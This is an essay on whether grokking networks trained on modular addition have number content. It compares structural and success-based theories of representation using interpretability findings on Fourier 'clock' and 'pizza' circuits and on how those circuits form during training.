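# Grokking as a Test of Structural and Success-Based Theories of Number Content

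## The question and the networks that raise it

Philosophers and cognitive scientists say that an internal state has content when it is about something. A belief that the bus is late is about a bus. Theories of content try to explain what makes this so for people, animals and machines. Small neural networks that learn arithmetic are a good test case for these theories because researchers can read off every quantity inside them throughout training, and because many of them show grokking, a rise to near-perfect accuracy on unseen problems long after the network has learned to answer all its training problems correctly.

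*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) includes snapshots of one network at different points of this change. After 1,000 rounds of training, the network answered every training problem correctly and about a tenth of the unseen ones. After 20,000 rounds, it answered every problem of both kinds correctly. The two snapshots therefore give the same answers to the training problems, but the later network's internal codes for the numbers form a recognizable pattern and the earlier network's do not. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a similar network after grokking and describes a circuit that codes numbers as angles and adds them by combining the angles, so that its structure mirrors addition. If both snapshots answer "2" to the same problem, does each contain a state that is about the number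 two, does only the later one, or does neither?

### Addition on a seven-position clock

The problems all come from modular addition, which is addition on a clock with p positions. The answer is the remainder when the ordinary sum is divided by p. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, illustrate it with an ordinary clock face, on which five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. When p is 7, as in a drawing in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, the positions are 0 to 6. Adding 4 to 5 then means starting at 5 and moving forward four places, through 6, 0 and 1, to 2, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

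This clock has 7 × 7 = 49 problems, counting 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 separately. An experimenter trains the network on the answers to a random selection of them and holds back the rest to test it. The table below shows one such split, with the 15 training problems filled in and a dot for each of the 34 unseen ones.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | · | · | · | 3 | · | · | 6 |
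| **1** | 1 | · | · | · | · | 6 | · |
| **2** | · | · | 4 | · | · | 0 | · |
| **3** | · | 4 | · | 6 | 0 | · | · |
| **4** | · | 5 | · | · | · | · | 3 |
| **5** | · | · | · | · | 2 | 3 | · |
| **6** | · | 0 | · | 2 | · | · | · |

Very different procedures give the same answers in the filled cells. One is a list of the 15 answers, with "0" as the reply to anything not on the list. It gets all 15 training problems right and happens to get 4 of the 34 unseen ones right too. It has an entry for 5 + 4 but none for 4 + 5. Another procedure is to go round the clock, which gets all 49 right. The training problems themselves do not favour either procedure. The usual names for this contrast are memorization and generalization. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes memorization as storing particular training examples by rote, and generalization as extracting a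 regularity that also gives right answers on new ones.

Real experiments use larger moduli. Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of p = 113, which gives 12,769 problems, and trained on 30% of them. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses p = 97, with 1,882 problems for training and 7,527 held back.

### What the network receives and what training changes

The network receives each number as a token, an arbitrary label for one position on the clock, rather than as a numeral with digits. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, each token enters as a row of 113 places with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, so the token for 5 starts out no closer to the token for 4 than to the token for 1. Renaming the seven positions of the small clock with unrelated words would not change the learning problem. Anything the network comes to contain about the order of the positions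 must therefore come from the pattern of right answers.

The network has an embedding for each token, a list of numbers (128 in Nanda and colleagues' network) that stands in for the token in all later computation. Other numbers, called weights, determine how the network combines two embeddings into a score for each possible answer. Embeddings and weights start out random, and training adjusts both.

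Accuracy is the share of problems on which the network gives the right answer the highest score. Loss is a finer measure of error. The scores are converted into probabilities, and the standard loss on one problem is −ln q, where q is the probability of the right answer. If the network assigns 0.4 to "2" for 5 + 4, and less to each other answer, the answer counts as correct and the loss is about 0.92. If that probability rises to 0.99, the answer still counts as correct, but the loss falls to about 0.01. Training adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss on the training problems.

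Experimenters often add weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training and so favours solutions that need smaller ones. It is one reason why a network can keep changing after its training loss is near zero. By then the loss has little effect on the weights, but weight decay continues to shrink them.

### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the effect in *Grokking* in January 2022, from work at OpenAI. Power and colleagues (2021) had shown an earlier version at a conference workshop. The finding was partly an accident, because a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*. Engineers normally stop when the training loss is near zero and the loss on unseen problems has begun to climb, since more training then seems only to entrench the memorized answers. This run continued, and the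 network became accurate on problems outside its training data. The team named the effect after "grok", a verb the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for very thorough understanding.

The best-known curve from *Grokking* is for division on a 97-position clock, not addition. Power and colleagues trained the network on half of the table and left out weight decay to show how late generalization can come. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on unseen problems hardly moved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the grokking delay as the ratio of the two times, around a thousand in this case.

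The usual curve is less extreme for addition. Nanda and colleagues trained five copies of their network from different random starting points. In each copy, training accuracy soon reached 100% while accuracy on unseen problems stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through all the training problems), accuracy on unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. They found the same pattern with other prime values of p and other network designs.

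The delay depends on the settings. When a larger share of the table is used for training, the two accuracies rise together. Pearce and colleagues describe networks that only memorize with too little weight decay, grok with more, generalize straight away with more still, and learn nothing with too much. Nanda and colleagues got no grokking on addition without weight decay or some similar constraint. But the famous division run had no weight decay, so it cannot be part of the definition of grokking, though it causes grokking in many set-ups.

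In a side experiment in *Grokking*, Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training problems with answers from other problems picked at random, so that no rule of arithmetic fitted them. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. A network of this size can therefore store answers that have nothing to do with addition, so a perfect training score is weak evidence that anything inside it mirrors addition.

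The delay in grokking makes it useful for testing theories of content. In most learning, right answers on the training examples and a mechanism that works in general appear at about the same time, so a philosopher who ties content to the answers will reach the same verdict as one who ties it to the mechanism. In grokking, the general mechanism can appear thousands of epochs after the right answers on the training examples.

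### Content, vehicle and correctness condition

Machine learning researchers use the word "representation" all the time, often to mean only the list of numbers inside a network. Liu and colleagues label their late snapshot "Representation Learning" and their early one "Overfitting", but they also call embeddings with no structure a "random representation". Their use of the word therefore doesn't settle the philosophical question of what, if anything, such a list is about.

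Philosophers distinguish a vehicle from its content. Martínez (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Mental Representation*, uses "vehicle" for the part of a system that carries content, or might carry it. In a network, the vehicle can be an embedding, a set of weights or an activation pattern (the values the network computes on the way to a particular answer). Content is what the vehicle is about, and the condition under which the vehicle represents accurately specifies that content. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, calls this the satisfaction condition.

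In the earlier example of 5 + 4, once the network has processed the tokens, it contains an activation pattern that leads to the answer "2". If that pattern has the content that the sum is 2, it is correct if 5 and 4 do sum to 2 on the clock. By contrast, if the embedding of the token "5" is about the number five, it is neither right nor wrong on its own, just as the word "dog" is neither true nor false. Martínez calls such content subpropositional, meaning that it supplies part of something that can be correct.

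Egan explains the distinction with an adding device. On her definition, a physical system computes addition when its states can be mapped to numbers so that the states for any two numbers cause the state for their sum, as when the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5. If one reads tokens and answers in the obvious way, the memorizing network fits this pattern on the 15 filled cells of the small table and breaks it on most of the others, while the network after grokking fits it on all 49. This difference is real, but it doesn't resolve the puzzle, because the mapping may be only a convenience for the observer who draws it up. Martínez gives the example of tree rings. A forester can read a tree's age from them, but nothing in the tree reads them, and they represent nothing to the tree. The experimenters likewise read a certain token as "5", but that doesn't settle whether any state is about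 five for the network, in whatever sense a theory can give that phrase.

### Whether a state has content, and which

It is easy to confuse the question of whether a state has any content at all with the question of which content it has. Martínez calls these the representational status question and the content question, and notes that some theorists insist on answering them together while many treat them as largely independent.

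A wrong answer does not settle whether a network's states have content. Suppose the memorizing network, which was not trained on 3 + 6, answers "6" instead of the correct 2. A child who gave that answer would have a false belief about numbers, and a belief must have content to be false. Egan and Martínez both hold that any theory of content must allow for such misrepresentation. The network's error therefore fits two descriptions equally well. The network may have a state with the false content that the sum is 6, or a state with no content that merely leads to an output the experimenter marks wrong. Right answers do not settle the question either, since a bare list also produces them, so choosing between the descriptions requires a theory of content.

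Power and colleagues point out that when p is prime, addition on a clock with p − 1 positions and multiplication of the nonzero numbers on a clock with p positions are the same operation under different labels. With p = 7, one can rename the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 of a six-position clock as 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. The sum 2 + 3 = 5 then becomes 2 × 6 = 5, which is true on the seven-position clock because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Every other sum becomes a true product in the same way. Because the tokens are arbitrary labels, nothing in a network's training data distinguishes the two tasks. One could therefore be sure that the network's states have content and still not know whether they are about sums or products.

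### Two families of theory and their apparent dates

According to structural theories, internal states are about numbers when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the numbers, much as a map mirrors the layout of a place. Since anything resembles many other things in some respect, most versions also require that the system use the match. According to success theories, a state is about numbers because it leads to right answers, where a checker (a stored label, a program or a person) marks answers right or wrong. The condition under which the state leads to a right answer determines what it is about.

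A structural theory seems to imply that a grokking network first has number content when it develops the circuit that mirrors addition. A success theory seems to place this thousands of epochs earlier, when the network is still memorizing and gives its first correct answers. Defenders of the two theories could agree on every measurement of the training run and still disagree about whether the early network has number content. These dates are inferences from the theories, not claims their defenders have made, and no published work appears to have applied both kinds of theory to grokking.

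Neither date is as precise as it looks. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit forms gradually, and well before accuracy on unseen problems jumps, so a structural theorist has to decide how much of a circuit is enough. A success theorist has to decide how much success is enough, because an untrained network that guesses at random on the seven-position clock will get about 7 of the 49 problems right, and few people would say those lucky answers have content. The two families of theories may also not be rivals. Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, argues that some theories long treated as rivals answer different questions about representation and so complement each other. If structure explained why a state represents at all and success explained what it represents, the early snapshot would fail the structural condition however many problems it got right,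 and the apparent disagreement over dates would need restating.

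## What a network computes after grokking, and how the circuit forms

A structural theory can date number content to the arrival of a circuit only if there is a definite circuit. Nanda and colleagues found one by analyzing a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained it on the 113-position clock for 40,000 epochs, with weight decay set to 1. Each problem enters as three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and the network produces its 113 scores, one per possible answer, at the equals sign. The network has a single layer with two parts. Four attention heads copy information from the tokens for a and b to the equals sign, and 512 neurons then process the result. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

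### Adding by turning

The Fourier circuit places the numbers on a circle in a layout set by a frequency k. The number t sits at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/p, so each step from one number to the next is k/p of a full turn. On the seven-position clock, frequency 1 gives the ordinary clock face, with neighbours about 51.4 degrees apart. Frequency 2 doubles every angle, so the numbers run round the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Addition works equally well on either circle, because the angles of a and b add up to the angle of a + b, and full turns leave the position unchanged just as adding multiples of p leaves the remainder unchanged.

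The network has no single quantity for the angle. It has the cosine and sine of the angle, which together fix the point on the circle. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the attention heads and neurons combine them by the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score by a third identity:

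cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is the cosine of the angle between the sum and the candidate, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The output weights also add up the scores from several frequencies.

For 5 + 4 at frequency 1, the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43), which is −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. Those are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle of the number 2. The table below shows how every candidate scores at frequencies 1 to 3. A seven-position clock needs only these frequencies because frequencies 4 to 6 repeat their cosines.

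| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The wrong answers all tie at −0.5. For any wrong candidate, the cosines at frequencies 0 to 6 are the horizontal coordinates of seven evenly spaced points on the unit circle, so they sum to zero. Frequency 0 contributes 1, so the other six sum to −1. Those six form three pairs of equal values, and frequencies 1 to 3 include one from each pair, so they sum to −0.5.

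Frequency 1 alone would give the right answer here, by 1 to 0.62. On a clock with 113 positions, the right answer's lead at a single frequency is tiny. Nanda and colleagues calculate that at frequency 14 an answer eight positions away from the right one scores 0.998, so a little noise could push it above the right answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves removes the near tie. If the five frequencies this network uses had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and that wrong answer about 1.4.

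The identities require multiplication, which neurons of this kind cannot do directly, so attention does some of it. The weight a head gives the token for a, relative to the token for b, varies as a wave in a and b. The head multiplies this weighting by the waves it copies from the embeddings, and the result contains the products in the identities. Two of the four heads do this, each at one frequency. The other two have opposite weightings that cancel out, so they only make the embedded waves larger. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these two heads compensate.

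### Evidence that the network uses the circuit

A procedure that would work might not be the one the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues examined the network with the Fourier transform, which rewrites any pattern over the 113 positions as a sum of waves at 56 possible frequencies. After training, the embeddings had sizeable components at only six of these frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are called the key frequencies.

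The rest of the network fits the same description. The weights from the neurons to the scores are a sum of ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each key frequency, plus a remainder of less than 0.55% of their overall size. The neuron activity that these weights pass to the scores contains the products that the identities require, in nearly the right proportions. For example, the cosine identity requires equal and opposite coefficients on its two products, and at frequency 14 they are 44.6 and −43.6. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the waves of one frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in activity.

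Interventions show that the network's answers depend on the pattern that the good fits revealed. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten waves from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

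The description is still an approximation, since it leaves 79 neurons without a good fit and about 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained. But removing the other frequencies from the scores improves the network's performance, so they look more like leftovers than a second method of adding.

The other four copies of the network learned the same procedure with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. All of them add correctly, though the embedding for 5 in one would not work in another. The circuit doesn't depend on delayed generalization, since Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in networks that trained on 60% or more of the table and generalized immediately.

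### Two measures of the hidden change

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could look for it in saved versions of the network from earlier in training. They defined two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the key frequencies in its scores. A low value means that the circuit alone is enough to answer problems. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems when they remove the key frequencies and keep everything else. A low value means that the network can answer those problems without the circuit. They expected a memorized solution to spread over many frequencies, so removing a few would hardly damage it.

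The two measures, together with the ordinary losses, divide the main training run into stages.

| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Loss on unseen problems | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

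At the end of memorization, the network answers its training problems without using the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs its answers to these problems stay correct, but excluded loss rises, which means that those answers depend more and more on the circuit. The mechanism behind a correct "2" for 5 + 4 can therefore change completely while the answer stays the same.

Accuracy on unseen problems jumps later, during cleanup. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to networks that learn other mathematical operations, the jump comes late because the memorized solution acts as noise that badly hampers the general one, and grokking occurs when the general one becomes competitive. Weight decay favours the circuit, which needs smaller weights, and gradually removes the memorized solution. Before that happens, an experimenter who filters the scores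 can already recover arithmetic structure from a network that gets most unseen problems wrong.

The boundaries between the stages are bends in smooth curves, and the epoch numbers come from one run. All five copies finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, but they reached the later stages at different times.

Both measures also rely on hindsight, because researchers know the key frequencies only from the finished network. If they had stopped the run at epoch 5,000, they could not have calculated restricted or excluded loss as defined above. As a partial solution, Nanda and colleagues suggest calculating excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which they report gives broadly similar curves. They also use the Gini coefficient, which measures how far the weights are concentrated on a few frequencies, whichever those are. It rises slowly through the first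 two stages and steeply during cleanup. A structural theorist who dated the circuit by this concentration would therefore put it later than one who used the rise in excluded loss.

### Rings in the embeddings

Liu and colleagues had already plotted a transformer's embeddings in 2022, along the two directions in which they vary most, and in the late snapshot the embeddings form a ring. A smaller network for an 11-position clock also arranged its embeddings in a circle. Each of its embeddings has only two numbers, so a flat plot shows them in full.

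Liu and colleagues' explanation of why such structure produces right answers on unseen problems is easiest to follow for ordinary addition. Their toy network adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose that 6 + 8 is a training problem and 5 + 9 is unseen. If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, those of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, so the decoder receives the same input and gives 14 in both cases. Liu and colleagues counted how many pairs of problems with the same answer also had the same embedding sum. They also predicted a network's accuracy over the whole addition table from its embeddings alone, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. The structure explains the success on unseen problems, at least in this toy setting.

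On a circle, two pairs with the same sum can have halfway points that match only in direction. On the seven-position clock, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both make 2. At frequency 1, the point halfway between 5 and 4 lies in the same direction from the centre as the point halfway between 6 and 3, but the first is 0.90 from the centre and the second is 0.22. Some networks use the direction of the halfway point to add.

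### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "clock" to the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, and described a second one, called "pizza". Both represent a and b as points on a circle. A clock network multiplies sines and cosines to get the point on the circumference for a + b. A pizza network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. The midpoints for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The disc therefore divides into slices, with two opposite slices for each answer, and the network finds the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint.

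The difference shows in the scores. At a single frequency, they are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. At frequency 1 on the seven-position clock, a clock network gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3, while a pizza network gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 6 + 3. The pizza method fails when two numbers lie directly opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock, the halfway point is the centre for both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. A pizza network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another.

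Zhong and colleagues tested the two formulas on networks with p = 59. In one network they fixed the attention weights at a constant value, so attention could no longer multiply. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores at each frequency, and the clock formula for about 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8% when they cut its embeddings down to one circle, and was 91.4% with three circles. A second network, with ordinary attention, behaved like a clock and reached 100% with three circles. They also varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two procedures. Strong attention favours the clock, while weak attention favours the pizza, which needs only an absolute value that these neurons can easily compute.

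Once all their circles are in place, clock and pizza networks both answer every problem correctly, so we cannot tell them apart by their answers alone. Both also have embeddings laid out like a clock, but they differ in the states they compute from those embeddings. In a clock network, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 lead to the same point because the state depends only on the sum. In a pizza network, they lead to different points on the same line, and the state also carries information about how far apart the two numbers were. Anyone who uses a structural theory to assign content to these intermediate states will have to decide whether that difference matters.

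Many networks do neither. Among the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy on unseen problems, only 34.31% had circular embeddings. The share was about 10%, 12% and 6% for those with two, three and four layers. Some of the others arranged their numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those procedures for later study. Their test for a circle is strict, so some of the rejected networks may have imperfect circles. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the report by Nanda and colleagues that every network they trained with weight decay that generalized correctly used some variation of the Fourier circuit. Their finding probably holds only for designs close to the ones they tested.

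### What later work confirms and revises

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) has since reported the circuit in recurrent networks, which process tokens one after another. It shows by intervening on the weights that high accuracy depends on the same sort of frequencies. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) uses persistent homology, a mathematical method for detecting holes and loops in a cloud of points, and finds that loops emerge in the network's states during grokking. This analysis doesn't assume that the states are waves.

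*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of a single, more abstract procedure. This procedure is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Each frequency only narrows down the answer, but together they determine it. If this is right, whether two networks share a structure depends on how abstractly one describes them.

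Two other studies intervened on the embeddings. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), patterns in the embeddings were absent during memorization and became clear as accuracy on unseen problems started to rise. When the experimenters kept the embeddings fixed at their random starting values, no pattern formed and the network did not grok. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) tested networks that began with ready-made embeddings, for p = 113. A network that began with sine and cosine embeddings memorized its training problems and generalized perfectly at the same time. One that began with embeddings from a GPT language model, which carry general information about the numbers, still generalized late. It therefore seems that most of the delay comes from finding a suitable code for the numbers, and that general information about numbers does not replace that code.

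Networks trained on multiplication also grok, but they had seemed to use a messier procedure that involved every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to the method of analysis, which listed the numbers in their usual order, an order that suits addition. For multiplication, the numbers should be listed as successive powers of a fixed number, so that multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. This is the relabelling of sums as products that Power and colleagues pointed out. When the analysis used this order, the embeddings of a transformer trained on multiplication for p = 113 also reduced to a few frequencies. An observer who tried only the usual order would have missed the circle.

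### How some frequencies win out during training

The work described so far doesn't explain why a network ends up with, say, frequencies 14 and 35 rather than 13 and 36. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain this for a simpler network with one layer of 512 neurons and p = 23. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. After training, each neuron has a single frequency. Its input and output weights are waves, and the phase of the output wave (the position of its peaks) is twice that of the input wave.

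Each frequency in a neuron therefore has a misalignment D, the gap between twice its input phase and its output phase. If α is the size of the wave in the input weights and β its size in the output weights, then early in training they grow at about these rates:

growth of α ≈ 2p × α × β × cos D

growth of β ≈ p × α² × cos D

Growth is fastest when D is zero, and training also pushes D towards zero. Because the growth rates increase with α and β, any early lead gets larger. He et al. compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment will very probably come to dominate the neuron. The proof assumes very small starting weights, training on the whole table and neurons that square their input, but the experiments found the same single-frequency pattern with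 ordinary neurons. Chance differences in the starting weights therefore partly determine which vehicles come to code the numbers.

He and colleagues also show how imperfect neurons together produce a reliable answer. Each neuron contributes a wave that peaks at the right answer, plus noise that depends on the neuron's phase. When the phases are spread evenly, most of the noise cancels. In their version with squaring neurons, two false peaks remain, at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 on the seven-position clock, these are at 3 and 1. In suitable units, their formula gives 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for each false peak and −1 for every other position, so the right answer still scores highest, but less clearly than in the ideal circuit.

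Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that this analysis presupposes the link between waves and addition by starting from waves. They derive the link from the training data. In a full addition table, raising *a* by one moves every right answer forward by one. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under all such shifts, and the equations for early training split into a separate set for each frequency. On this account, the regularity of the answers leads training to waves, and the starting weights determine which ones survive. They describe weight decay as a threshold because a frequency that grows too slowly shrinks away before it can take over.

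The most direct challenge to the original stages is a grokking run in which He and colleagues trained their p = 23 network on 75% of the table. At the end of memorization, around step 2,200, one frequency was already starting to dominate in each neuron, with noise at the others, which they call a "perturbed Fourier solution". The network already got about 70% of the held-out problems right, but only because its design treats 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 as the same problem. It failed completely on problems held out in both orders. Two stages of generalization followed. Until about step 10,000, the remaining training loss strengthened the leading frequencies while weight decay pruned the others. After that, weight decay alone slowly finished the pruning.

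Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, describe the key frequencies as unused during memorization. The two findings may be compatible, since the networks differ in design, modulus and share of training data, and the measurements differ too. He and colleagues looked for waves in the weights, whereas restricted and excluded loss detect only waves that affect the scores. If the weights of the 113-position network also contained faint waves during memorization, its structure would have begun to form before epoch 1,400, and the start of circuit formation would mark when that structure began to affect the answers.

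## Number content from structural correspondence

A wave can be present in a network's weights for some time before it affects any of the network's answers. Structural theorists disagree about whether such an idle pattern could already be about numbers. The disagreement starts from the problem that, if mirroring is defined loosely enough, any seven states mirror addition on the seven-position clock, even in an untrained network.

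### A map and a relation

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) defines a structural correspondence as a map that assigns an internal state to each item in some domain so that the relations among the states match the relations among the items.

For modular addition, this takes a map f and a relation R. The map gives each number from 0 to p − 1 a state of its own, so f(5) is the state for 5. The relation holds, or fails to hold, among three states taken in order. Together they form a structural correspondence with addition if, for all numbers a, b and c on the clock,

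R(f(a), f(b), f(c)) holds exactly when a + b = c mod p

where "mod p" marks addition on the clock. On the seven-position clock there are 343 ways to choose a, b and c. R has to hold for the 49 that make true sums and fail for the other 294.

The rings in grokked networks are an example. Let f(a) be the point for a on the frequency-1 circle, and let R hold when the angles of the first two points add up to the angle of the third, ignoring full turns. In the earlier example, the angles for 5 and 4 added up to the angle for 2, so R holds for the points for 5, 4 and 2, but fails if any other point replaces the one for 2.

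The relation among the states can differ in kind from the relation it mirrors. Williams cites place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots excite each other strongly, so the strength of a connection mirrors the nearness of two places. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, compares her adding device to the "tower bridge" picture from the philosopher Robert Cummins (1989). The device's physical steps form the lower span, the sums form the upper one, and the map from states to numbers forms the towers that join them.

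Real networks fit the definition only roughly, because their rings are uneven and somewhat noisy. Few structural theorists would object to a rough fit. O'Brien and Opie require only that the relations among the states preserve some of the relations in the domain, and *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) treats structural similarity as a matter of degree.

### Who holds structural theories

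These theories are appealing partly because they seem to exclude mere detectors. Artiga (2026) describes a dispute over whether a mechanism can count as a representation if it responds to one specific stimulus and has a particular effect. Defenders of liberal views think it can, but critics consider that standard too low. Structural representations have to meet a higher standard because they work more like maps.

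Cummins holds the purest version in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996). *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (Millikan 2021) presents the book as a case for a different sort of theory from those that explain content by use, causes or what a state indicates. According to *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008), Cummins complains that use theories make explanations vacuous. If leading to right answers is part of what makes a network's states about numbers, then saying that the network answers correctly because its states are about numbers explains nothing.

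Cummins and several colleagues went further in *Representation and unexploited content*, arguing that a representation can have content that its system cannot currently exploit. One of the networks in *Let Me Grok for You* is a good example. It began with ready-made sine and cosine embeddings that formed rings before the first training step, when the later weights had not yet been trained to add with them. On Cummins's view, the embeddings would already have their structural content at that point, though most other structural theorists would say that they had none yet.

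These other theorists differ over what must be added to the correspondence. Swoyer (1991) emphasizes reasoning with the representation to learn about the thing it represents. O'Brien and Opie require that the system interpret the structure. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require that the correspondence cause the system's success, and Shea (2018) requires something similar but also allows plain correlations to give states content.

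Gładziejewski (2015) argues in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* that a representation must resemble its target, guide action, be usable when the target is absent, and allow the system to detect errors. The last condition is hard for an adding network to meet. Once training stops, nothing in the network detects a wrong answer. During training, the training program compares the network's answers with the right ones, so whether the network meets the condition depends on whether that program counts as part of the system.

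### Any seven states will do

The mathematician Max Newman raised the triviality objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Russell had claimed that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge, since any collection with enough members can be arranged to have any given structure.

The seven-position clock shows how easy it is to construct a structural correspondence. The seven embeddings of an untrained network are random, so no two are the same. Once they are named 0 to 6 in any order, R can be defined as the list of the 49 triples of embeddings whose names make a true sum on the clock. R meets the definition because its triples were chosen to meet it. Any seven distinct objects, such as coins, would work as well. The 5,040 ways to assign the names give 840 different relations, each a perfect copy of addition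 on the clock. The same method produces relations that mirror subtraction or even a table filled in at random. If correspondence were enough for content, the untrained network would represent all of these.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, meet the same problem when they ask what it takes for a neural network to encode a set of logical statements. Their definition uses a map from the network's states to interpretations of the statements. If any map is allowed, even a network that always settles into one state encodes every possible set of statements, because one can simply declare that the state means whichever set one chooses. They compare this with John Searle's remark that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, given a suitable way of matching states of the wall to states of the program. They also cite a simple network that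 computes either "and" or "or", depending on how one groups its states.

Allowing only relations with a physical basis, such as distance or angle, rules out bare lists. This helps against the untrained network, but it isn't enough. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour. These differences are real and might by chance mirror some relation in the person's surroundings, but they represent nothing because no process in the brain responds to them.

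### The match has to do some work

The standard reply to the triviality objection is that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams quotes a summary by Lee and Calder (2023) with three conditions: the system undertakes some task, the outcome depends on a mechanism with a part that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is.

Williams splits the requirement into causal sensitivity and success relevance. Causal sensitivity requires later processing to respond to the relations among the states, which rules out relations among the colours of neurons. Success relevance requires the match to help explain why the system succeeds. For example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances between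 its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids would not help explain how well the frog catches flies.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make this a causal claim. They use James Woodward's account, on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changed X alone would change Y. Here X is the degree of similarity between the representation and its target, and Y is the degree of success. They imagine an experimenter who distorts the connections among a rat's place cells after the rat has learned a maze. If the rat relies on the match between its internal map and the maze, the more the experimenter distorts the map, the worse the rat should do at finding food.

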